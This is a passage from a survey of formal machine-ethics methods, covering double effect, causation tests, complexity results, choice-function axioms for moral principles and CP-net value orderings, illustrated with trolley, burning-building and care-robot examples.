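The result of the means test depends on how the designer describes the case. The footbridge model has a single variable for the man, who is either on the bridge or dead on the track. But his body stops the tram, and would do so even if he survived. If the designer uses one variable for where the man is and another for whether he is alive, the program can delete his death while leaving his body on the track. The tram still stops, so his death becomes a side effect, and if pushing is neutral, the plan meets all five conditions. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. A designer who wants to forbid the push has to decide that the man's death and his presence on the track are too closely connected to separate.

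The proportion condition also varies. If pulling the lever would kill one person and save another, the total is zero, so Lindner and colleagues would forbid it. Berreby and colleagues' rule would permit it, because the rule forbids an action only if the bad effect involves more people than the good one. Other researchers have written versions of such principles in the situation calculus, another logic of action.

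### Three ways to represent means and intentions

Berreby and colleagues use the event calculus, a logic for reasoning about how events change the world over time. They implement it in answer set programming, in which the programmer writes rules and a solver searches for consistent sets of conclusions. Events start and stop *fluents*, which are facts that can change, such as the train being on a certain section of track. Some events are actions, and others happen automatically once their preconditions hold. An event causes the fluents it starts, and a fluent helps cause any event that has it as a precondition. The program can follow these causal links from an action to a death.

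The model contains both trolley options for saving five people on section 4 of the main track. If the agent pulls the switch, the train runs along the side track and hits the person there. That collision plays no part in saving the five, who were safe once the train left the main track. If the agent pushes the onlooker, the train hits him on section 2 of the main track and stops before it reaches the five. One of the program's rules forbids an action that causes an undesirable event which prevents another undesirable event. The push breaks this rule, so the solver returns pulling the switch as the only permissible action.

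This improves on an earlier program by Pereira and Saptawijaya. As Berreby and colleagues complain, that program contained a statement labelling the killing in the footbridge case as intentional, so its programmers had already answered the moral question. However, the new program does not represent intentions separately, because Berreby and colleagues treat using an event as a means as equivalent to intending it and apply one set of rules to both. A bystander who pulls the switch because he has always wanted the man on the side track dead would therefore pass their test.

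HERA, a software library for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents", can rule out the malicious bystander's action. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) describes its models, which contain yes-or-no variables for actions and consequences, an equation for each consequence, utilities, and a list of what the agent intends by each action. In the switch case, one equation makes the man's death true if the agent throws the switch, and another makes the five deaths true if the agent does not. To represent the malicious bystander, the designer would add the man's death to the list of intended consequences, and the action would then fail the condition against bad intentions.

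HERA counts a harm as a means if a good consequence would not have happened without it. In one example, a care robot falsely tells the elderly Mr Smith that it will go to the junkyard unless he exercises more. He believes it, exercises and becomes healthy. The false belief has a utility of −1 and his health +5. The robot intends only his health, so the lie passes every condition except the one about means, which it fails because he would not have exercised without the false belief. If the designer marks lying as bad in itself, the lie also fails the act condition.

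Here too, a small difference between formulas can change what is allowed. HERA's formula forbids a bad consequence from causing a good one, while Dennis's version of the condition requires anything a bad consequence causes to be bad. If a medicine's bitter taste, which is slightly bad, makes the patient ask for a glass of water, which is neutral, HERA's formula allows this but Dennis's does not.

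HERA can also apply other principles, including utilitarianism, to the same model. Lindner and colleagues suggest that when the principles disagree, a robot could express uncertainty and ask people what they think is right. In a pilot study by Stellmach and Lindner, 80 participants watched a video of a robot explaining a moral dilemma and its decision. According to the abstract on Lindner's web page, *Felix Lindner Publications*, participants who did not already know the dilemma blamed the robot more for the same action when it expressed uncertainty.

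*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) treats intention in the most detail. Its "deontic cognitive event calculus" adds operators for knowledge, belief, desire, intention and obligation to the event calculus. In the paper's trolley cases, which have two people on the main track instead of five, the agent knows what situation it is in and believes, correctly, that it ought to prevent those two deaths. The program infers from this that the agent intends to prevent them. The designers supplied the obligation, arguing that experimenters also tell human subjects whom to save.

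Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test for means removes the harm and everything involved in it. In the switch case, the program deletes every formula that mentions the person on the side track, and the trolley still leaves the main track. In the footbridge case, deleting every formula about the person pushed leaves nothing to stop the trolley. This avoids the problem of closeness, because the deletion removes the person's body as well as his death. But as they acknowledge, the test gives odd results when the two effects involve the same object. Suppose a vaccination gives a patient a sore arm and later makes her immune. Deleting every formula about the patient also deletes her immunity, so the sore arm counts as a means and the vaccination fails the test.

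The push failed only the means condition. The reported running times for the two cases total a little over four seconds, with fewer than 40 formulas describing each case. The paper also states a condition that the other two systems lack, that the agent would rather not have to perform the action at all. The program leaves out this condition because it requires difficult reasoning about what the agent would prefer in other circumstances.

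Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also want to check systems that other people have built. They imagine two self-driving systems that each have to hit either a human or a dog, and each hits the dog. One of them has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. The outcome is the same, but only the system without this intention complies with the doctrine. An inspector therefore needs access to a system's intentions as well as its behaviour. Knowing its utilities is not enough. An agent may assign a high utility to winning a million dollars but not intend to win it, because it thinks success is too unlikely. The inspector could ask the system what it intends, but would then have to trust the answer.

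### Why causation is hard

HERA uses a "but for" test to determine whether one event caused another. Event A is a but-for cause of event B if both happened and B would not have happened without A. To check this, the program sets A to false, leaves the other equations unchanged and recalculates B.

Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel apply the but-for test to an overloaded boat that is about to sink. The crew can save the other three passengers by throwing the biggest person overboard. The boat sinks if they do not throw him, and he dies if they throw him or the boat sinks. If "they throw him" is set to false, the boat sinks and he still dies, so according to the test, throwing him overboard did not cause his death.

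HERA's version of double effect permits throwing him overboard, and would do so even if his death counted as an effect, because his death is not what keeps the boat afloat and three survivors outweigh one death. But suppose the crew had to throw three people overboard to save one. HERA's proportion condition counts only consequences that the action causes, so it leaves out the three deaths and the action passes. If a better causal test included them, the total would be 1 − 3 = −2, the action would fail and everyone would die. The crew surely do cause the three deaths, which matters for judging their responsibility. But when they are choosing what to do, it also matters that the three will die either way, so a single notion of causation may not work for both judging responsibility and choosing an action.

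The but-for test also fails when two causes are each sufficient. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel give the example of a plan in which someone switches on a lamp and lights a candle in order to see an object. Either would provide enough light, so the object would still be visible if just one were missing, and neither is a but-for cause of its visibility. If a robot gives a patient two doses of a drug and either is enough to kill, the test likewise implies that neither dose caused the death.

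The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a test in 1985 that handles such cases. His NESS test counts something as a cause if it is a *necessary element of a sufficient set* of conditions that actually held. One such set contains "the lamp is on", "the object is in the room" and "nothing blocks the view". Together these conditions are enough to make the object visible, but without the lamp the other two are not. The lamp is therefore a cause, and a set with the candle in its place shows that the candle is too. The lamp counts as a cause even though the candle was also burning, because the test does not require a cause to be necessary for the outcome.

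The test also gives the natural answer for the boat, that the man drowned because he was thrown into the open sea. Being thrown in is enough to drown him, and the other conditions in the set are not enough without it. The boat's sinking cannot be a cause, because the boat did not sink and the set includes only conditions that actually held.

The NESS test can still misidentify causes if it ignores the order of events. Berreby and colleagues discuss a case in which Suzy shatters a bottle with a rock while Billy stands by, ready to throw his own if she does not. Suzy is a NESS cause and Billy is not, because he never threw. But if Billy also throws and his rock arrives just after hers, a test that ignores timing would count him as a cause too, because his throw happened and would have been enough to break the bottle. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022)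 formalises the NESS test for models in which events turn one state into the next, and the sufficient set is part of a state. With such a model, we can check what was sufficient when the bottle broke. Suzy's rock had reached it and Billy's was still in the air, so only her throw counts as a cause.

Berreby and colleagues try to avoid counterfactuals by treating an event as the cause of whatever it starts, even if something else would have started it otherwise. This works for Suzy, but they also need to represent prevention, which involves a counterfactual because someone can only prevent what would otherwise have happened. In their definition, an event prevents a collision if it removes a precondition somewhere in the chain leading to the collision, all the other preconditions hold, and the collision does not occur. How much responsibility each agent bears when several contribute to a harm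 is a separate question.

### From single actions to whole plans

Judging a plan one action at a time can give the wrong answer. An action that temporarily lowers utility may be necessary for a much larger gain later, but a utilitarian who assessed it in isolation would have to forbid it. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel therefore apply each principle to the whole plan, an approach they returned to in a 2020 journal article.

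This makes the test for means more complicated. With the lamp and the candle, the program has to delete two effects at once to discover that the light was a means to seeing the object. Deleting every occurrence of an effect does not always work either. If someone presses a toggle switch twice, deleting the effects of both presses leaves the light's final state unchanged, but deleting the effect of only one changes it. The program may therefore have to try every combination of occurrences, and there are over a million combinations if an effect occurs 20 times in a plan.

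Lindner and colleagues consider three other principles about harm. *Do no harm* permits a plan if every bad fact in the final state would remain whichever actions the agent skipped. *Do no instrumental harm* is the means condition on its own. The *Asimovian* principle permits a plan only if every harm in its final state would also have occurred under every alternative plan. In both trolley cases, this principle forbids every option, including doing nothing.

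The table gives their verdicts on the two trolley plans, and how hard it is to check an arbitrary plan against each principle.

| Principle | Pull the lever | Push the man | Difficulty of checking a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology (no bad actions) | permissible | impermissible | polynomial time |
| Do no harm | impermissible | impermissible | co-NP-complete |
| Do no instrumental harm | permissible | impermissible | co-NP-complete |
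| Double effect | permissible | impermissible | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarianism | permissible | permissible | PSPACE-complete |
| Asimovian | impermissible | impermissible | PSPACE-complete |

Some principles are harder to test than others because they require different comparisons. For deontology, the program checks each action in the plan once for negative utility.

For the principles in the co-NP row, the program compares the plan with versions that leave out some of its actions or effects. The number of versions grows exponentially, but a computer can quickly confirm that a given version shows the plan to be impermissible. The class co-NP consists of problems for which every "no" answer has a short, easily checked proof. A "complete" problem is as hard as any in its class. Lindner and colleagues prove that testing for do no harm is co-NP-complete by using the choice to keep or skip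 an action to represent making a variable true or false. Checking a plan can therefore be as hard as showing that no assignment of truth values satisfies a logical formula, and no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

Utilitarianism and the Asimovian principle require comparing a plan with everything else the agent could have done. A better alternative may be nothing like the original plan, and it may be exponentially long, so presenting it may not give a proof that is quick to check. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that its hardest problems are harder than any in co-NP.

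The proof for utilitarianism adds two facts, each worth 1, to any planning puzzle. The agent can achieve the first immediately, but the second only by solving the puzzle. A plan that achieves only the first is the best available, and so permissible, exactly when the puzzle has no solution. Judging whether a plan is permissible is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether a puzzle is solvable, which is PSPACE-complete.

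These are worst-case results for plans whose effects are certain. They do not show that a robot with a short plan and few options would have trouble. Deciding whether a plan exists at all is already PSPACE-complete, yet planning programs are still useful, so utilitarianism is not uniquely impractical.

The definitions also depend only on the final state, so a plan that injures someone and then heals them counts as harmless. A designer who objects to this can add a fact such as "someone has suffered an injury", which becomes true when the injury happens and stays true.

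### What the designer has to supply

The designer has to put in that extra fact by hand, along with the list of variables, the effects of each action, the utilities and, in HERA, the intentions. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) raises this as an important concern about HERA, because an agent cannot revise its own causal model when it learns something new or enters a new environment.

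*A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017) divides its system into four models. One describes events and another traces their causes, and neither contains any ethics. A model of the Good evaluates events, and a model of the Right uses these evaluations, the causal information or both to decide which actions are permissible. A designer can replace one model and keep the rest, for instance to compare two ethical theories on the same case.

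Berreby and colleagues say they want to move the burden of moral reasoning from the programmer to the program. They partly succeed, because nobody has to write down a verdict for each case. But the designer still has to specify which rights and values count, and the general rules also contain moral assumptions. In their theory of rights, any event that involves people and does not violate a given right is good in relation to that right. A conversation about the weather is therefore good in relation to the right to property, which seems too broad a definition of good.

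An agent can also learn some of the missing information. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel illustrate this with a robot that can either bake people a cake or kill three of them, but does not know whether cakes are good or bad, or whether deaths are. It starts with four models, one for each combination, and gives each a probability of 0.25. It assumes that people praise a good thing with probability 0.8 and a bad thing with probability 0.2, and the reverse for condemnation. When it sees someone praise a cake, Bayes' rule raises the probability of each of the two models in which cakes are good to 0.4. When it then sees someone condemn a death, the probability of the model in which cakes are good and deaths are bad rises to 0.64. Under double effect, baking is now permissible with probability 0.8 and killing with probability 0.2.

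Praise for the cake would not help a utilitarian robot decide what it ought to do. The deaths are worth 3 or −3 and the cake only 1 or −1, so the decision depends only on whether deaths are good or bad.

In this example, the robot learns only the utilities. The designer still writes the list of intentions and the equations that connect actions to consequences. Lindner and colleagues hoped that robots would eventually learn whole models by observing actions or talking to people.

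## How can rival formal versions of a moral principle be compared?

Researchers who formalise the same moral principle often produce different tests. The two formal versions of double effect, for example, differ on whether a plan that saves one person and kills another is permissible. Running rival versions on examples shows where they differ, but someone then has to judge each example by intuition. In 2024, Limarga, Song and colleagues proposed a more systematic comparison in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics*. They treat each principle as a choice function, which selects the permissible plans from those available, and ask which general axioms it satisfies.

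### Five principles

Let Π be the set of available plans. Limarga and colleagues assume that the robot can carry out every plan in Π and that each plan reaches an acceptable goal. A principle EP returns the subset EP(Π) of permissible plans, which may be empty. Two of their five principles use a number, called goodness, that the designer assigns to each state. The other three use a list of sentences that the designer marks as harmful, such as "an employee is injured".

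- *Utilitarianism* permits a plan if no plan in Π leads to a state with greater goodness.
- *Hedonism* permits a plan if it leads to a state with greater goodness than the initial state.
- *No new harm* permits a plan if every harm that is present afterwards but not beforehand would be present after every plan in Π.
- *Remove harm* permits a plan if every initial harm that remains afterwards would remain after every plan in Π.
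- *Harm avoidance* is the Asimovian principle from the trolley cases under another name. It forbids any harm that some plan in Π would avoid.

The name "hedonism" is confusing because philosophers normally use it for the view that only pleasure is good in itself, and this test is not defined in terms of pleasure. Under all three harm principles, a harm does not count against a plan if no available plan avoids it. A plan passes harm avoidance exactly when it passes the other two.

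### The burning building

Limarga and colleagues imagine a robot in a building full of employees when a fire starts on the top floor. The robot can extinguish the fire, evacuate the employees or call the fire department, and it can combine these actions in any order. The employees will be hurt unless the robot evacuates them immediately, and the damage to the building grows until the fire is out.

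If goodness is the number of uninjured employees, utilitarianism permits the five plans that begin with evacuation, including one that stops there and lets the building burn. Hedonism permits no plan, because everyone starts unhurt and no plan can improve on that.

Limarga and colleagues report that if goodness combines injuries and fire damage in a single number, evacuating and then extinguishing the fire ties with doing the same things in the opposite order. The robot may therefore let people get hurt to save more of the building. To avoid this, they rank plans by safety first and use the state of the building only to choose among the safest. The robot must then evacuate people before extinguishing the fire, and may call the fire department afterwards. Hedonism permits nothing in either version.

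The verdicts of the harm principles depend on what the designer lists as harmful:

| What counts as harm | No new harm | Remove harm | Harm avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries | evacuate first | any plan | evacuate first |
| The fire | any plan | extinguish first | extinguish first |
| Both, equally | evacuate first | extinguish first | no plan |

The fire is already burning, so it is an old harm, while any injuries would be new harms because nobody is injured at the start. When both kinds of harm count, the robot has to evacuate first to satisfy one principle and extinguish the fire first to satisfy the other. Harm avoidance requires satisfying both principles, so it permits no course of action.

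This dilemma depends on how the designer describes the fire. A robot that evacuates everyone and then extinguishes the fire leaves nobody hurt and nothing burning. If the only harmful sentences were "an employee is injured" and "the building is on fire", harm avoidance would permit that plan. Limarga and colleagues count the harm from the fire as removed only if the robot deals with the fire first, presumably because of the damage done in the meantime, so their results rule the plan out.

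### The axioms

Limarga and colleagues adapted seven axioms for choice functions that Lindström used in *A Semantic Approach to Nonmonotonic Reasoning* to study default reasoning. In Lindström's setting, the function picks out the most plausible possible worlds instead of the permissible plans. Four of the axioms matter most here. In each, Π′ is a subset of Π, ⊆ means "is contained in", ∩ gives the plans that two sets share, and ∅ is the empty set.

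- *Consistency preservation*: if Π ≠ ∅, then EP(Π) ≠ ∅. Whenever there are any plans, at least one is permissible.
- *Chernoff*: EP(Π) ∩ Π′ ⊆ EP(Π′). A permissible plan stays permissible when other plans become unavailable.
- *Aizerman*: if EP(Π) ⊆ Π′, then EP(Π′) ⊆ EP(Π). Taking away impermissible plans never makes another impermissible plan permissible.
- *Arrow's condition*: if EP(Π) ∩ Π′ ≠ ∅, then EP(Π′) = EP(Π) ∩ Π′. If some permissible plan remains available, the permissible plans in the smaller set are exactly the remaining ones that were permissible before.

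Arrow's condition implies Chernoff. It is also called "independence of irrelevant alternatives", but it differs from the condition of that name in Arrow's theorem, which concerns voters' rankings.

The table gives the results. All five principles also satisfy the other three axioms.

| Principle | Consistency preservation | Chernoff | Aizerman | Arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | yes | yes | yes | yes |
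| Hedonism | no | yes | yes | yes |
| No new harm | no | yes | no | yes |
| Remove harm | no | yes | no | yes |
| Harm avoidance | no | yes | no | yes |

The paper's table gives the results shown here, but the text of its main theorem lists none of the seven axioms for hedonism. The definitions show that the table is right. Let G be the set of plans that improve on the initial state. Whether a plan belongs to G does not depend on what else is available, so EP(Π) = Π ∩ G. For any subset Π′ of Π, EP(Π′) = Π′ ∩ G = EP(Π) ∩ Π′. Arrow's condition, Chernoff and Aizerman all follow. The omission looks like an oversight, because the theorem does say that hedonism satisfies Independence, the property that a plan's status never depends on its alternatives.

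The same reasoning separates two versions of the rule against doing harm. Limarga and colleagues' formula for "no new harm" does not test whether the agent caused the harm, although they say the principle captures the idea that an agent should not be actively responsible for harm. If the robot calls the fire department before doing anything else, it violates this principle, even though the fire is what injures the employees. The do-no-harm principle from the trolley cases, which *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) also uses, forbids a plan only if the plan causes a harm. The employees would have been injured without the phone call, so on a but-for test the call did not cause their injuries and the principle permits the plan.

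Whether a plan causes a harm does not depend on which other plans are available, so the causal version, like hedonism, satisfies Chernoff, Aizerman and Arrow's condition. Assuming that a robot that does nothing causes nothing, the causal version also permits at least one plan whenever doing nothing is an option. A designer can therefore have a rule against harm that always leaves the robot a permissible plan, but this rule also allows the robot to do nothing when it could save people from a fire.

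The 2022 paper's utilitarianism also differs in that it compares a plan's final state with every reachable state, not only with the results of the plans in Π. Suppose every plan in Π delivers a parcel, but the robot could do more good by abandoning the delivery to help someone. Limarga and colleagues' version permits the best of the delivery plans, while the 2022 version permits none.

### Why the harm principles fail Aizerman

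Suppose plan 1 leads only to harm A and plan 2 leads only to harm B. While both plans are available, each harm is avoidable, so "harm avoidance" permits neither plan. If plan 2 becomes unavailable, harm A becomes unavoidable and plan 1 becomes permissible. Removing one impermissible plan therefore makes another permissible, which violates the Aizerman condition. The example also works for "no new harm" if A and B are both new, and for "remove harm" if both are present at the start and each plan removes one of them.

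The burning building example gives the same result when injuries and the fire both count as harms. If the robot's extinguisher is empty, no plan removes the harm from the fire, so harm avoidance permits evacuating the employees. If the extinguisher is full, harm avoidance forbids evacuating them.

The Aizerman axiom applies only when a subset of plans contains every plan that was permissible in the larger set. It therefore cannot fail for the reason Limarga and colleagues suggest, which is that the larger set may contain harm-reducing plans that the subset lacks.

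Arrow's condition gives a better explanation. Suppose that at least one plan in Π is permissible, and we remove only impermissible plans to get Π′. Then Π′ still contains every plan that was permissible in Π, so EP(Π) ∩ Π′ = EP(Π), which is not empty. By Arrow's condition, EP(Π′) = EP(Π), so no new plan has become permissible and Aizerman holds. A principle that satisfies Arrow's condition can therefore fail Aizerman only when EP(Π) is empty. This agrees with a lemma by Lindström that consistency preservation and Arrow's condition together imply Aizerman.

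When EP(Π) is empty, Aizerman requires EP(Π′) to be empty for every subset Π′ of Π, so removing options never resolves a dilemma. Hedonism satisfies this because a plan that fails to improve on the initial state still fails to do so when other plans are removed.

### Is an empty choice a mistake?

An obvious objection to harm avoidance is that it leaves the robot in the burning building with an empty set of options when it has to do something. The usual reason for consistency preservation is that some terrible options are better than others. Evacuating the employees is surely better than phoning the fire department and waiting, but harm avoidance rejects both equally.

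Limarga and colleagues reply that the axiom is less compelling for ethics, since in some situations every available plan may be wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether such situations exist. Vallentyne (1989), in *Two types of moral dilemmas*, distinguishes obligation dilemmas, in which more than one action is obligatory, from prohibition dilemmas, in which no available action is permissible. An empty choice is a prohibition dilemma. He argues that the case against the possibility of obligation dilemmas is much stronger than the case against prohibition dilemmas, which most of the debate has ignored.

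*A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) warns against counting every hard choice as a dilemma. Someone who cannot help all of several equally needy people does not necessarily wrong the ones they leave out. Harm avoidance does not allow for this, because it absolutely forbids every avoidable harm, including harms that the robot merely allows. According to *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas*, determining whether morality can ever absolutely prohibit *allowing* something could settle the debate. If it cannot, the burning-building dilemma comes from a flaw in the harm-avoidance principle.

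We can see where the dilemma comes from by restating harm avoidance as a comparison between plans. One plan beats another if it avoids a harm that the other involves, and a plan is permissible if no other plan beats it. Plans 1 and 2 beat each other, so neither is permissible.

One repair is to let a plan beat another only if its harms are some, but not all, of the other's. Neither plan then beats the other, so both are permissible. With finitely many plans, the new principle always permits something, and it satisfies Chernoff and Aizerman. But it fails Arrow's condition. If we add plan 3, which leads to harms A and C, plan 1 beats it, so only plans 1 and 2 are permissible. If plan 1 then becomes unavailable, plan 3 becomes permissible alongside plan 2.

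By a standard result in choice theory, a principle that satisfies both consistency preservation and Arrow's condition for every finite set of options must choose the top of a single ranking, possibly with ties. A designer who wants both properties therefore has to say how harm A compares with harm B. Treating them "equally" in harm avoidance does not settle this, because either harm is then enough to rule out a plan, whereas a ranking that treated them as equally bad would permit either plan.

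The empty choice in the burning building looks more like a gap in the instructions than a tragic dilemma, since most people would readily put the employees before the building. If A and B were the deaths of two different people, a designer might have good reason not to rank them. An empty choice could then be a useful signal, if the robot has a fallback such as asking a human. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (2019) allows dilemmas of this kind because it permits only the options that all the highest-ranked applicable principles permit. Dennis describes an uncrewed aircraft that avoids such dilemmas by favouring the plans that violate the fewest and least serious principles.

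### How much do the axioms settle?

Limarga and colleagues also test the principles on eight properties drawn from ethics. For example, *maximal welfare* requires that no available plan be better than a permissible one, and *beneficence* requires that a permissible plan improve on the initial state. They propose that a formal principle is well defined if and only if it satisfies all of its distinguishing properties.

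This helps catch slips, but it is a weak test of whether the principle is any good. Some of the properties nearly repeat the definitions. Most also apply only if some plan is permissible, so a principle that forbids every plan satisfies them automatically. Such a principle satisfies 14 of the 15, failing only consistency preservation, whereas utilitarianism satisfies 10 and harm avoidance 7.

A characterisation theorem would be more informative, because it would list properties that only one principle, or one class of principles, can satisfy. Lindström proves such a theorem, showing that a choice function satisfies Chernoff and an axiom called Gamma if and only if there is a fixed preference relation for which the function always selects exactly the options to which no available option is preferred. Gamma says that an option chosen from each of several sets is also chosen from all of them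 combined.

Limarga and colleagues say that they have no such result, but three of their properties are enough for utilitarianism. Maximal welfare excludes every plan that is not among the best. Consistency preservation ensures that at least one of the best plans is permissible. *Aggregationism*, their name for the property that any plan at least as good as a permissible one is also permissible, then makes the other best plans permissible too. This is not a deep theorem, since two of the three properties already refer to goodness. It also leaves open how to calculate goodness from the welfare of individuals, which is what utilitarians usually mean by aggregation. Dietrich and List (2017) show more generally, in *What Matters and How it Matters*, that any moral theory in a very large class can be represented by specifying which properties of the options matter in a given context and how they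 matter.

The axioms are also open to dispute. The economist Amartya Sen criticised consistency conditions on choice, and *Nonmonotonic Reasoning and the Foundations of Rational Choice* analyses his critique with a technique from AI. In one of Sen's examples, a polite guest takes an apple if there are two in the bowl but leaves the last one. This violates Chernoff, because taking a particular apple stops being acceptable when the other is removed. The designer can restore the axiom by treating "taking the last apple" as a different action, but must then know in advance which differences between situations matter morally.

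All five principles are consequentialist, so two plans with the same final state always get the same verdict. The comparison therefore leaves out duties to keep promises and the doctrine of double effect, which can distinguish such plans by their means. Harm is all or nothing, so injuring one employee can count the same as injuring fifty. Limarga and colleagues leave degrees of harm, uncertainty, and deontological and hybrid principles to future work. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) handles uncertain outcomes by planning with several moral theories at once, using the test case of whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it. It offers a planning method rather than an axiomatic comparison.

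Abramowitz and Mattei (2025) offer a broader framework in *Axiomatic Choice*, though they do not use it to compare moral principles. Their axioms can restrict the situation, the rule used to decide, the outcome, or any combination of these. They call a situation an impasse if no decision in it obeys the axiom.

They also show that a rule derived from an axiom can violate that axiom every time. Suppose that, under an axiom, "yes" is acceptable in case 1 only if the agent's rule is always to say yes, and "no" is acceptable in case 2 only if its rule is always to say no. The derived rule is then to say yes in case 1 and no in case 2. An agent with this rule has neither of the acceptable rules, so all of its decisions violate the axiom. This cannot happen if the axiom depends only on the situation and the outcome, but it can if the designer also cares about how the agent reaches its decisions.

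## How can values be represented as preferences and rewards?

A robot that always has a permissible plan, and chooses consistently as the available plans change, in effect chooses from the highest-ranked plans available. When a decision involves several values, such as safety, privacy and property, the designer has to build the ranking from them. The designer can put the values in strict order of priority, or score each plan on each value, weight the scores and add them up.

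### Priorities and weights

*Have a Break from Making Decisions, Have a MARS* (Badea, 2022) describes a program that can work either way. In the main example, from research on value-based argumentation, Hal is a diabetic who urgently needs insulin. He can take some from the house of Carla, who is also diabetic, without her knowledge. The relevant values are Hal's life, Carla's life and property. An action scores 1 on a value it promotes, −1 on a value it demotes and 0 on any other. Taking the insulin scores (1, −1, −1) and leaving it scores (−1, 1, 1).

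Under lexicographic priority, an agent compares options on the most important value and considers the next value only if they tie, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then by their second. A selfish Hal who puts his own life first takes the insulin, whatever happens to Carla or her property.

A weighted sum can lead to the opposite choice. Suppose the weights are 3 for Hal's life and 2 for each of the other two values. Taking the insulin then scores 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, and leaving it scores −3 + 2 + 2 = 1. Hal leaves the insulin even though his life has the largest weight, because the other two weights add up to 4.

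Badea's program can combine the two methods. It groups values into layers, adds up the scores within each layer, and gives higher layers strict priority over lower ones. An egalitarian Hal puts both lives in the top layer, where each action scores 0. Property then breaks the tie, and he leaves the insulin.

Large enough weights can also reproduce strict priority. With weights of 9, 3 and 1, a weighted sum ranks any two actions exactly as the selfish Hal does, because a one-point lead on his life is worth 9 and the largest possible losses on the other two values total 2 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 8. This works only because the scores have limits. If scores can be any whole number, which Badea also allows, a large enough loss of property can outweigh Hal's life, whatever fixed weight his life is given.

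Setting a threshold for each value avoids trade-offs between them. In *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics*, Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024) let an agent accept a description of the world only if it meets the threshold for every value. If the thresholds are 1 for privacy and 2 for law enforcement, a description that scores 2 and 1 respectively fails, while one that scores 1 and 3 passes. They link this to satisficing consequentialism, which requires only that consequences be good enough. They leave open how the agent should choose when several actions pass.

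### Preferences that depend on circumstances

These methods usually assume that a value's importance stays the same across situations. Badea suggests changing the weights when a value's importance depends on the situation. Another option is a conditional preference network (CP-net), which builds this dependence into the preferences themselves.

A CP-net is a graph with one node for each feature of an outcome. An arrow from one feature to another means that preferences about the second depend on the first, and each feature has a table of the preferences about it. These preferences are *ceteris paribus*, as the subtitle of *CP-nets* (2011) indicates, meaning that each compares outcomes that differ only in the feature concerned.

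Suppose a self-driving car chooses a route, which is either the main road or a street with a school on it, and a speed, which is either fast or slow. An ethical ordering might contain three statements:

- The main road is better than the school street.
- On the main road, fast is better than slow.
- On the school street, slow is better than fast.

The graph has a single arrow, from route to speed. To compare two outcomes, we look for a chain of changes from one to the other, each altering one feature for the better. Here the chains connect all four outcomes in a single ranking: main road fast, main road slow, school street slow, school street fast.

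A CP-net can leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. Suppose Ann prefers the school street because it is shorter, and prefers to go fast on either road. Her favourite outcome is going fast on the school street, and her least favourite is going slowly on the main road. But her net does not rank going fast on the main road against going slowly on the school street, because each is better in one respect and worse in the other.

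Finding the best outcome is easy if the arrows contain no cycles. As *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules* (2022) explains, a program can give each feature its preferred setting in order of dependence. Deciding whether one outcome beats another is computationally hard, because the program may have to search through very many chains.

### How far are a user's preferences from an ethical ordering?

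In *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* (2018), Loreggia, Mattei, Rossi and Venable proposed representing a user's preferences and an ethical ordering as CP-nets and measuring the distance between them. According to a summary in *Building Ethically Bounded AI* (2018), the agent may follow the user's preferences only if the distance is below a threshold. Otherwise, the agent can use the comparison to suggest a more compliant decision.

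A simple distance between the two nets adds 1 for each pair of outcomes that they order in opposite ways and ½ for each pair that only one of them orders. The table compares the ethical ordering with the preferences of Ann and another user, Ben, who prefers the main road but likes to go fast everywhere.

| Pair of outcomes | Ethically better | Ann prefers | Ben prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| main fast, main slow | main fast | main fast | main fast |
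| school fast, school slow | school slow | school fast | school fast |
| main fast, school fast | main fast | school fast | main fast |
| main slow, school slow | main slow | school slow | main slow |
| main fast, school slow | main fast | no order | main fast |
| main slow, school fast | main slow | school fast | no order |
| **Distance** | | **4½** | **1½** |

With a threshold of 2, the car may follow Ben's preferences but not Ann's. This causes no problem while the main road is open, because Ben's favourite outcome is also the best one ethically. If the main road is closed, the car will drive fast past the school. Ben's ordering differs from the ethical one on the only comparison that now matters, but the distance gives that pair the same weight as any other.

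The distance also depends on which statement differs. Ben's net reverses only the ethical net's statement about speed on the school street. Reversing the statement about routes instead would give a distance of 4. *CPMetric* (2018) makes the same general point, that a small change to a CP-net can produce a very different ordering, which is why these researchers compare the orderings and not the nets.

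Comparing whole orderings soon becomes impractical, since 20 yes-or-no features give about a million outcomes and 550 billion pairs. Loreggia and colleagues therefore use approximations, and *CPMetric* trains a neural network to estimate the distance. In their experiments, conforming to the ethical principles did not significantly reduce the quality of decisions as judged by the users' own preferences. This is encouraging for users on average, but someone like Ann would presumably notice the difference.

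In a set of slides, Rossi also considers merging the two nets and giving priority to the moral one. In this example the ethical ordering ranks every pair, so Ann's and Ben's preferences would never affect the merged net's result. A threshold leaves users more freedom, but it sometimes allows choices that are wrong.

### Scoring norms instead of actions

Carles Sierra, Nardine Osman and their co-authors use preferences to judge norms. They model the world as a set of states and the possible transitions between them. For each value, they score a transition from −1 to 1 by how much better or worse the new state is than the old one. A norm changes which transitions are possible. Its alignment with a value is the average score of the transitions that agents can make when the norm is in force.

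Suppose a care robot is outside a resident's door and can do one of three things, with these made-up effects:

| Action | Privacy | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Knock and wait | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Enter without knocking | −0.5 | +0.4 |
| Leave | 0 | −0.6 |

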